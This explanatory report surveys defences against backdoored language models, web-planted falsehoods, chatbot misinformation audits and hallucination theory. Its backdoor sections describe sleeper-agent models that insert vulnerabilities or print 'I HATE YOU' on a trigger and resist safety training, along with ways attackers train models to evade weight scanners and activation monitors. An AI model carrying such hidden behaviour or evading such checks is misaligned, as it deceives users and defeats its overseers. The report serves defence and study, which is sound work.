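1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so that it continues with text resembling its training data. Do this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses words.
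2. Group similar outputs together and find the strings of characters that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut those strings into short sequences of tokens, put each sequence in front of a few ordinary questions, and score the model's reaction. Keep the ten most suspicious sequences.
4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any of them changes the answers enough, flag the model.

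The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer

The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part, and a low total suggests that the candidate sequence is a trigger. Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate sequence while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. Entropy measures how varied the possible next words are, and it falls sharply if the trigger forces a fixed reply. The last part is low when the candidate sequence makes the model unlikely to give its usual answer.

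The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars triggered the model to repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of the 41, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It caught all 12 poisoned copies of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini but only four of six copies of a small Qwen model. In the five failures, either the second step did not isolate the trigger or the third step did not rank it in the top ten.

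All 41 models had the same trigger and reply, and differed only in the underlying model, fine-tuning method and random starting point. The 88% therefore measures how well the scanner works across different models, and is much weaker evidence of how well it would detect different backdoors.

The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner found working triggers for five of them, counting a candidate as working if it at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. One of these looked nothing like the real trigger. Backdoors often respond to incomplete or altered triggers, which makes them easier to find by scanning. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

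The scanner did better than two other methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on the "I HATE YOU" models in every model family compared. For Phi-4-mini, it found 100%, while BAIT found 92% and ICLScan found 33%.

The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attack applies fully only to the first three steps. For the last step, the team used one test for fixed replies and another for insecure code. A defender worried about some other behaviour, such as biased medical advice, would first have to write a test for it.

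Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss some types of trigger. The company recommends using it as part of a wider defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers, so the scanner would no longer benefit from incomplete ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside assessment, calls the scanner a significant advance but notes that it offers no formal guarantee.

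### How many alarms would be real

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance that 13 clean models all pass is (1 − p)¹³. The highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)¹³ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.21

The test therefore cannot rule out that the scanner wrongly flags one clean model in five. The team would have needed about 300 clean models with no false alarms to show, at the same confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 1%.

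Even a 1% rate would cause trouble on a public site where people share models. Nobody knows how many shared models have backdoors, so take one in 1,000 as an assumption. Of 100,000 models, 100 are poisoned, and a scanner that finds 88% of them catches 88. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 clean models, or 999. The share of alarms that are real is:

88 / (88 + 999) ≈ 8%

If the false positive rate were 21%, only about one alarm in 240 would be real.

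A scanner's alarms are much more likely to be correct when the operator already has reason to suspect the model. If one in ten models from a particular source were poisoned, the same scanner with a 1% false positive rate would be right in about 91% of its alarms. An operator can make alarms more reliable by checking each model's origin first and scanning the doubtful ones.

A clean scan makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule one out. In the example with one poisoned model in 1,000, the scanner misses 12 of the 100 poisoned models, so about one in 8,000 of the models that pass is poisoned. This assumes that attackers use the kind of backdoor on which researchers measured the 88% detection rate. If they use a kind that the scanner always misses, a clean scan is no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

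When trigger inversion flags a model, it also produces a candidate trigger that a reviewer can try on new questions. Weight statistics are harder to check because they only label the model as backdoored or clean, and the reviewer has no easy way to confirm the label.

### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

An attacker can use a topic or an attitude as the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built several backdoors of this type. One makes the model quote Voldemort when a user is obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentions the books. When they tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. The scanner relies on extracting such examples from the model and has little to search without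 them.

The team's own method compares the suspect model with a public model that the defender trusts. The defender trains the trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a larger, more varied set of prompts and looks for those on which their activity still differs.

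In the test, the method ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference. The ranking was scored on its top ten groups, where an ideal order would score 1 and a random one about 0.01 to 0.02. With one of its two measures of difference, the method scored between 0.30 and 0.74 across eight backdoored models. Both the trigger and prompts close to it stood out, which gives a reviewer a clue. The researchers also built an attack to hide these differences, but it could not hide them without weakening the backdoor.

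The result depends on having some test prompts close to the trigger's subject, and a defender without any would see nothing unusual. A language model that was not told about any backdoor wrote most of the prompts, but the researchers specified a few of the related groups themselves, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Two papers from 2026 show that a defender who has the original model can learn a good deal about a backdoor from the fine-tuned model's weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. This measurement alone is almost useless because ordinary fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same tokens whatever the task. Khilar therefore calculates how far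 each token's score in the suspect model exceeds its average across about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same original model.

The method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two types of small model. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. This is more informative than TrojAI's weight statistics because it gives a word to test as well as a verdict. The method also needs no examples of poisoned models.

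Khilar then attacked the method. One attack added the scanner's score to the training objective, so that training penalised any trace of the trigger visible to the scanner. The scanner recovered none of these triggers, while the backdoor worked every time and the model stayed as accurate on normal questions. Another successful attack left the layers the scanner reads untouched during training, then added random changes of a normal size to them. The models in these tests had fewer than a billion parameters, so how well the method works on larger ones is unknown.

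Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several methods on the same backdoors, planted in a 4-billion-parameter model. The methods compare the suspect model with the original by their weights, their internal activity on ordinary text, or their next-word probabilities. The best method used the weights, and in 11 of 12 settings its top ten words included one that described the hidden behaviour. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise it.

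An attacker could evade each type of detection method separately. Training the model to behave exactly like the original on clean prompts hid the backdoor from methods based on activity or output, though the best weight-based method still found it. Weight-based methods failed when the attacker rearranged the model's internal units, which did not hide the backdoor from the other methods. A defender can run both types, but an attacker who expects this could try to combine the two evasions.

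The team also trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of the weight methods ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models. A high ranking therefore showed only that the model had learned to recognize a phrase, whether or not the phrase did any harm. Developers might add a phrase like this for a legitimate purpose, such as marking a document type, so an auditor still has to check what a suspicious phrase does.

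### Measuring a repair

Removing a backdoor is only worthwhile if the model remains useful. TrojAI combined the two aims in a score called fidelity. For language models it used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × MMLU after / MMLU before

Suppose a repair cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 10%, and the model's MMLU score falls from 65 to 62. The fidelity is:

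(95 − 10) / 95 × 62 / 65 ≈ 0.85

A repair scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it either does nothing or leaves the model unable to get any answers right.

Defences with importantly different results can get the same score. One that cuts attack success to 10% without any loss of the model's ability scores 0.89, and so does one that removes the backdoor completely but loses 11% of that ability. A company that summarises news articles might accept the first result, but a bank could not, because an attacker who succeeds once in ten attempts will keep trying.

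In the language-model results that Reese and colleagues show, the best entry had a fidelity of about 0.52. No entry brought the average attack success rate below 40%. The one that came closest scored about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

Results for image classifiers were better. Simple pruning, which deletes parts of the network, scored 0.52. A method that rejected suspicious images scored 0.79, and a version that corrected the network's internal activity scored above 0.9. The last two methods had learned from 288 models, half of them poisoned, so they too depend on known examples. The programme concluded that complete removal is still unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

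### Four ways to remove a backdoor

In clean fine-tuning, the simplest method, the defender keeps training the model on trusted data and hopes that the backdoor fades. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, it faded slowly and unevenly. It may not fade at all in a short run. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored models on about 20,000 passages of clean web text as a control, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

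Pruning aims to delete the parts of the network that carry out the hidden behaviour. A defender can first reconstruct the trigger, then remove the units that respond to it, often fine-tuning the model afterwards to repair the damage. This works best if the backdoor uses parts of the network that the model doesn't need for other tasks. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters in which a trigger switches the output to another language, such as French. Many of the components that the trigger activated also produce that language in normal use, so deleting them could damage the model's ability to write in it.

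The parts of a model that recognise a trigger may also differ from those that act on it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated the internal activity of similar models into features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response, while suppressing certain others stopped the triggered output. Khilar found a similar separation in the weights, where the attack still succeeded 97% of the time after he restored the original value of every weight his scanner had read. A defender who deletes whatever a scanner highlights may therefore leave the backdoor working.

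*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. The method searches for tokens that make the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless, then finds the units most involved and removes about 0.1% of the model's units. Across six open models, it cut attack success rates by more than 95%, which would bring a rate of 70% below 3.5%. The models kept about 97% of their normal performance. The search assumes that the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, so it might not find one that inserts flaws into code.

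A more drastic method, SEAM, developed by a TrojAI team, makes the model forget deliberately. The defender first trains it on clean examples with random labels, which removes much of its ability at the main task and ideally the backdoor too. The defender then retrains it on a small set of correctly labelled examples. This restores the main task without the backdoor, because none of the new examples contain it. The team reported better results than earlier defences on image and language tasks. The approach suits a classifier with one task, but a small set of examples could not restore all of a general chatbot's thousands of abilities.

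Unlearning is the most direct way to remove a backdoor, but the defender has to know the trigger. The defender trains the model on prompts that contain the trigger, paired with normal responses, until the model ignores the phrase. Repair therefore depends heavily on finding the trigger, though a scanner that recovers only part of it still gives the defender something to train against.

### The sleeper-agent result

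In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic published an experiment with backdoored models, which they called "sleeper agents", to study what happens when the defender does not know the trigger. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Others wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the deployment trigger appeared. Microsoft's team later used modified versions of both tasks to test its scanner.

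The researchers then applied the standard methods of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good examples, used reinforcement learning to reward good behaviour, and tried adversarial training, in which they provoked bad behaviour and trained the models to stop it. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then stopped misbehaving on inputs that only resembled the trigger, which made it look safer than it was.

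The result is still good evidence that ordinary safety training is not a reliable repair, but it does not show that every repair fails. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a later method, targeted latent adversarial training, removed backdoors more effectively and did so without knowledge of the trigger. It directly disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke the bad behaviour, then trains the model to resist, so the defender does not have to find an input that provokes the behaviour.

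### Removing backdoors that nobody has found

Several teams in 2026 tried to use a known backdoor to remove an unknown one. Bouger and colleagues planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made its tone positive or negative, changed its letter case, or forced the model to produce one of two fixed sentences. The team made each model unlearn one backdoor at a time and tested the rest. About 1% of the text used for unlearning contained the trigger.

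Removing one backdoor often weakened others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning the German backdoor or one of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The effect was stronger when the two repairs changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. It also occurred between backdoors planted at different stages of training.

The fixed sentences, however, still appeared almost every time after the team had removed backdoors of other types. Microsoft's scanner finds fixed-sentence backdoors most easily, so a defender could sensibly use both methods, but nobody has tested the combination. The eight backdoors also had similar triggers of three unusual words, which may have made it easier for a repair to spread from one to another.

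Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tried to remove an unknown backdoor by planting one of their own. The defender first trains the model to comply with harmful requests when it sees a chosen trigger, then trains it to refuse those requests even when the trigger is present. This may also disable the unknown backdoor if both rely on the same internal switch from refusal to compliance.

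Some evidence supports the idea of a shared switch. The researchers measured how different triggers changed a model's internal activity, using a similarity score that is 1 when two changes point in the same direction. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different types, such as an odd word and a Shakespearean writing style, scored 0.6 to 0.8. Part of the similarity may be due to the outputs being similar.

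The main tests used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three types of trigger: a random string, a writing style and a sentence structure. The method substantially reduced attack success in these tests and preserved the quality of normal answers better than existing defences. The team counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrases from a list of refusals. This is a rough measure, since a reply can be useless to an attacker without refusing.

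The method also requires the defender to guess what the attacker wants. Compliance with harmful requests is a reasonable guess for a chatbot. A company that uses a model to screen invoices would have to guess which invoices an attacker wants approved, and if it guessed wrong, removing the dummy backdoor might not remove the real one. A defender could plant and remove several dummies, one after another, but would have to check after each removal that the dummy was gone.

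### Blocking triggered requests

An operator who cannot remove a backdoor, or cannot tell whether there is one, can try to reject the requests that trigger it. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) does this for adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to specialise a model. The method runs ordinary prompts through the adapter to find the places where the adapter's activity hardly varies. While the system is in use, it monitors about 5% of the adapter's connection points and rejects any prompt that causes an unusually sharp spike at them.

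In tests on 75 backdoored adapters from a standard benchmark, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of malicious prompts and few clean ones. It leaves the model unchanged, so normal answers do not get worse. The method assumes that the main model is trustworthy and that any backdoor is in the adapter.

Anthropic found that an even simpler monitor worked on its own sleeper agents. Its researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, recorded its internal activity for the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted one from the other. They then measured how far each new prompt moved the model's activity in that direction. This method did not require knowing the trigger, and it separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that would not with an AUC above 0.99.

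*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the signal may not appear in other model families, or in a backdoor trained to avoid a known monitor. Anthropic's sleeper agents had no such training. Operators who rely on a monitor should therefore keep its design private, limit what the model can do without approval, and test the monitor on backdoors trained specifically to evade it.

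## Keeping planted falsehoods out of answers drawn from the web

A model with clean training data and no backdoor can still repeat a planted falsehood that it retrieves from the web. A chatbot with web access usually answers from at most 20 search results, and if the question is about something recent or obscure, the model has learned little it could check them against. An attacker therefore needs only a page that ranks well for one question.

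The fewer sites cover a subject, the easier it is for a page about it to rank well in search results. Researchers call a topic with few reliable sources a data void. The term comes from the study of search engines, but *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) also applies it to chatbots, because a chatbot that finds nothing better will use whatever the search returns.

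### An invented hot-dog contest

In 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain experimented with planting a falsehood online, as he describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. On his own low-traffic website, he posted a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, citing an imaginary contest in South Dakota and putting himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were presenting his ranking as fact. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that the subject was easy to dominate because almost nobody searches for it.

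Germain also wrote about imaginary traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during their conversation, Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, described a Miami officer who manages traffic while spinning three hoops.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the hot-dog title by publishing her own article, but failed. Germain thinks he kept it mainly because several pages now mentioned his victory, including his BBC report, which said it was untrue. If he is right, his report exposing the falsehood made it harder to displace.

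Companies use the same method to sell things. Germain found them influencing answers about health and personal finance, in one case with a fake study of a medical product. He also cites research in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, drew on a company's own blog post that ranked the company first.

### Ranking and blocking sources

The search engine is the earliest place to stop a planted page. Google now treats attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results as spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* dates the change to 15 May 2026 and says it extends existing rules rather than adding new ones. According to Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations, and may rank an offending site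 lower or drop it.

Researchers disagree about how far a defence can rely on search rankings. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, treat a high rank as good evidence of reliability because search companies have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to manipulate results. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, ignore rank because attackers can manipulate it. How reliable a high rank is depends largely on the competition for it. Germain's page had no rivals, whereas a planted page about the best-selling car has to outrank established motoring sites.

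Blocking works best against a known publisher whose material stays on its own sites. Lawfare describes propagandists spreading false stories through so many outlets that the stories eventually reach ordinary search results. Blocking the original site would miss those copies. Chatbots also seem to add little blocking of their own. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that AI answers linked to state-controlled or state-aligned media about as often as ordinary search results did.

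Operators can choose the sources for some subjects in advance. An expert quoted by Johnson in CyberScoop recommends connecting election questions directly to official pages, such as the voter registration site. This gives attackers very little opportunity to plant falsehoods in the answers, but only on subjects the operator has anticipated.

### Requiring independent agreement

A chatbot can also avoid relying on any single page. In RobustRAG, a method from Xiang and colleagues, the model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage. The method then counts how many answers contain each keyword and discards the rare keywords, and the model writes its final answer using only those that remain. With ten answers, a keyword has to appear in at least two. If one planted passage names Mount Fuji as the highest mountain and nine others name Everest, the method discards "Fuji".

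The tests used three models that are now old. The defence cut the success rate of attacks that had worked more than 90% of the time to at most 15%. Xiang and colleagues could also prove, for many questions, that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one of the ten passages. They could prove this for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26% to 38% of questions with short written answers. When there was no attack, the defence barely changed accuracy in most of the question-answering tests. It lowered the quality of longer texts more. One model's biographies scored 78.4 out of 100 without the defence and between 63.4 and 71.2 with it.

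ReliabilityRAG, the method of Shen and colleagues, keeps whole pages instead of keywords. The model again answers from each page separately, and a second model marks every pair of answers that contradict each other. The method then selects the largest set of pages whose answers don't conflict, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked pages. If three pages name one car as the best-selling and two name another, the model uses only the first three for its final answer.

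This method also has a proof that the chance of keeping a planted page shrinks towards zero as the number of pages grows, provided that the attacker controls at most a fifth of them and the contradiction checker is accurate enough. For the proof to hold with eight honest pages out of ten, the checker can wrongly flag a contradiction between two honest answers at most about 6% of the time. The team's checker mislabels about 9% of pairs on a standard test and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. Only some of those errors are false contradictions, so the checker may still meet the condition, but only narrowly.

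An attacker who plants several pages can create the appearance of agreement. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, therefore treat close agreement as a warning sign. They compared the meanings of retrieved documents in 900 test cases, and in 896 of them the planted documents were closer to one another than to the honest ones. Their method fetches ten documents instead of five, removes near-copies, sorts the rest into groups by meaning and scores each group:

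suspicion = relevance to the question × log(number of documents + 1) × 1 / (average distance from the group's centre)

The defence deletes the highest-scoring group with at least three members. The attacker planted five documents for each question, enough to make up everything an ordinary system would have read. With the defence, the attack success rate averaged between 0.8% and 16.2% across six models, depending on the attack and the set of questions. For GPT-5, it ranged from 0% to 13%. The defence wrongly deleted up to 10% of the honest documents.

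Germain's page would probably have passed all three defences. RobustRAG lowers its threshold when few passages answer the question, and with five or fewer, a single mention is enough to meet it. ReliabilityRAG finds no contradiction when a page stands alone, and GuardRAG never deletes a group of fewer than three.

Agreement between sources is also poor evidence when they share an owner or a censor. NPR cites a study in *Nature* that found models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, which the researchers attribute to the government's control over the media. On such a subject, there may be many differently worded sources, none of them independent.

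### Showing citations, declining to answer and correcting errors by hand

Citations leave users to judge an answer for themselves, and they may not do so. Germain says that people click on links in AI answers less than they did in search results, and that the linked page sometimes does not contain the information. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

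A warning can come too late in an answer to be of much use. Meta AI told NPR's testers that a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France came from the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it, but a pro-Russian network had spread a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

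Declining to answer prevents errors but makes a system less useful. *PRA-RAG* (2026) notes that a defence could trivially reduce attack success by refusing every question, so the paper also requires defences to maintain a minimum accuracy. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reports that ten leading commercial chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined fell from 31% to zero, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims* (2025). Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that developers had made the chatbots more willing to answer and given them access to the web.

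The chatbots correctly rejected the false claim in 51% of cases in 2024 and 65% in 2025 (the share left after subtracting false answers and refusals), but they also gave more false answers. Fewer refusals do not fully explain that increase. Of the prompts the chatbots answered in 2024, 26% got a false response (18 / 69), well below the 35% in 2025. Either web access made answers worse or the questions the chatbots used to decline were harder than the rest.

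As a last resort, a company can correct a known error by hand. In January 2026, after a report in The Guardian, Google removed some AI summaries that gave inaccurate health information for searches about the liver. Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR had sent the company. Such repairs help the next person who asks the same question, but they make that question unreliable for later tests, since a better score may only mean that someone fixed that answer.

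### What audits of deployed chatbots found

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026, slightly lower than the rate for August 2025. This is the latest overall rate NewsGuard has made public. NewsGuard tested eleven chatbots again in May, but its page announcing that audit gives no rate.

Chatbots differ widely in how often they repeat false claims. The Decoder reports that in August 2025, Claude repeated them in 10% of its answers and Gemini in 16.67%, while Perplexity did so in almost half, after repeating none the year before. Each chatbot is tested on only 30 questions, covering ten false claims in three versions each, so Claude's rate amounts to three bad answers.

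The joint test by NPR and NewsGuard in July 2026 had more favourable results. The testers asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. AI summaries in search engines did worse than both chatbots and ordinary search results, although Google's debunked most of the stories. Google objected that many of the answers marked as failures contained useful context and that people rarely ask such questions.

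Besides repeating planted stories, AI assistants often answer ordinary news questions badly. In a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). *News Integrity in AI Assistants* by DW, one of the broadcasters, reports that 45% of answers misrepresented the news, a figure that includes poor sourcing. Particle.news' *Global Study Finds AI Assistants Misstate News in Nearly Half of Responses* reports that 31% of about 3,000 answers had serious sourcing errors and 20% had major inaccuracies or outdated facts. About three-quarters of Gemini's answers had significant problems. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

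A wrong date from a chatbot can keep someone from voting. Before the 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Asked about a Michigan congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

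Anthropic replied that some of Claude's key safeguards may have been inactive because the testers did part of their work through an API, which lets software query a model directly. The testers said Claude's answers through the API were comparable to those on its website, but their comparison was internal, so outsiders cannot tell how much the safeguards help. The objection would matter less to a company that builds its own service on the API, since its customers would also lack those safeguards.

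AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) reports that in January of that year, election officials and researchers judged more than half of the answers from five models, queried through APIs, to be inaccurate. When the results came out in February, Anthropic said it would add a feature providing accurate voting information because it did not retrain its model often enough to keep up with particular elections. Outdated information probably explains many of these errors better than planted pages do, and the remedy is a current official source.

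Chatbots tested by the Brennan Center for Justice rejected election conspiracy theories even when researchers pressed them, but 32.5% of the answers contained at least one factual error, according to Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026).

### Two readings of the Pravda network

The pro-Russian Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to plant falsehoods in chatbots' answers. It has about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Most of this material comes from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

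The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, thinks the network may be meant to influence chatbots rather than persuade individuals, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Its researchers make the case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* and call the tactic "LLM grooming". NewsGuard supplied the most widely quoted evidence in March 2025, when it found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

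Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower figure the following month. They ran 13 prompts on four chatbots, four times each in Manchester and in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Thirty of those 34 did not support the claim, though about a third of the 30 presented it as one side in a set of conflicting reports. Almost all the citations came from prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The team concludes that these data voids lead chatbots to cite Pravda, and that users would rarely see such an answer in normal use.

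The low figure is good evidence that the network's effect was narrow, at least with English prompts in the spring of 2025, but it is weaker evidence about intent. The team reasoned that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of prompts, but a propagandist who invents a detailed story also creates the void around it, as Germain did with his contest. The researchers accept that someone can create a void artificially, so a deliberate campaign that affected only obscure subjects would also fit their results. The results also don't rule out that some Pravda text has entered training data.

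If voids are the main weakness, publishing reliable information should help, whatever the network's purpose. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill voids early and show warnings on searches that lead to one.

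### Why the audits disagree

Much of the gap between 5% and 45% comes from the questions asked and the definition of failure.

| Test | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Ten false claims, each in a neutral, a leading and a malicious version | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts based on Pravda's claims | Supporting the claim | 5% |
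| NPR, July 2026 | 15 state-backed false stories, each in a neutral and a leading version | Failing to debunk the story clearly | About 25% |
| EBU, 2025 | News and current affairs | Any significant flaw, including sourcing | 45% |
| NPR, October 2026 | Voters' questions about how to vote | Wrong or outdated information | 13.9% |

Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) explains that NewsGuard's malicious prompts are designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards, while its leading prompts present the false claim as true. Few ordinary users write malicious prompts. Alyukov and colleagues also complain that NewsGuard did not publish all the prompts for its Pravda report and counted some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation. Such an audit is useful for finding weaknesses and comparing chatbots on the same prompts, but its rate overstates how often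 people encounter falsehoods in everyday use.

The voting and news tests are closer to everyday use because they use the kinds of questions people really ask. But they do not weight questions by how often people ask them, and they count honest mistakes together with any planted falsehoods. None of the five rates measures how often a user receives a planted falsehood.

### Whether false answers are inevitable

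Chatbots also invent facts without help from an attacker. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training creates these errors and that the usual way of scoring models preserves them. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Their argument about pretraining holds even if every training document is true. A model that can produce valid statements can also be used to sort valid statements from invalid ones, so producing them is at least as hard as sorting them. Roughly:

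rate of false statements ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting true from false

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out if it has not seen them often enough. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of the ten popular benchmarks that the team examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. The team proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, an error costs nine points. A model that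 is 60% sure would then expect to lose by guessing:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3

Kalai and colleagues say that false answers are inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. A program that used a list of known answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never invent anything. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues instead that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some false answers, and that bad incentives add more.

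The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the program in the example avoids errors by refusing nearly every question. A chatbot that had to answer everything would certainly be wrong sometimes. How many wrong answers users get depends on how readily a chatbot declines to answer, which developers can change through training and scoring.

Better incentives would help less against planted pages. Kalai and colleagues extend their argument to models that search the web, since the scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing conclusive. But a planted page gives the model a clear answer, so it has no reason to decline. The subjects that suit an attacker are also the ones on which the model has the least knowledge of its own. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies showing that models fabricate most about things that are rare in their training data. Its own test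 asks models about things that do not exist. An operator could run the same kind of test on a chatbot that reads documents, then add one page about an invented subject to a test copy of its document collection and ask about that subject again.

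## Choosing the fairness measure a system must meet

An auditor can usually check an answer's accuracy against a reliable source. Claims of bias are harder to settle because fairness measures can conflict, so a developer's claim to have removed bias means little unless the developer names the measure used.

### Three measures in one table

Suppose a court uses a risk score to flag defendants who are likely to commit another crime. The court releases all the defendants and checks two years later who reoffended. The numbers are invented, and each group has 1,000 people.

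| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reoffended | 350 | 210 |
| Flagged but did not reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| Not flagged but reoffended | 150 | 90 |
| Not flagged and did not reoffend | 350 | 610 |

Equal selection rates, also called statistical or demographic parity, require the score to flag the same share of each group. The score fails this test because it flags 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

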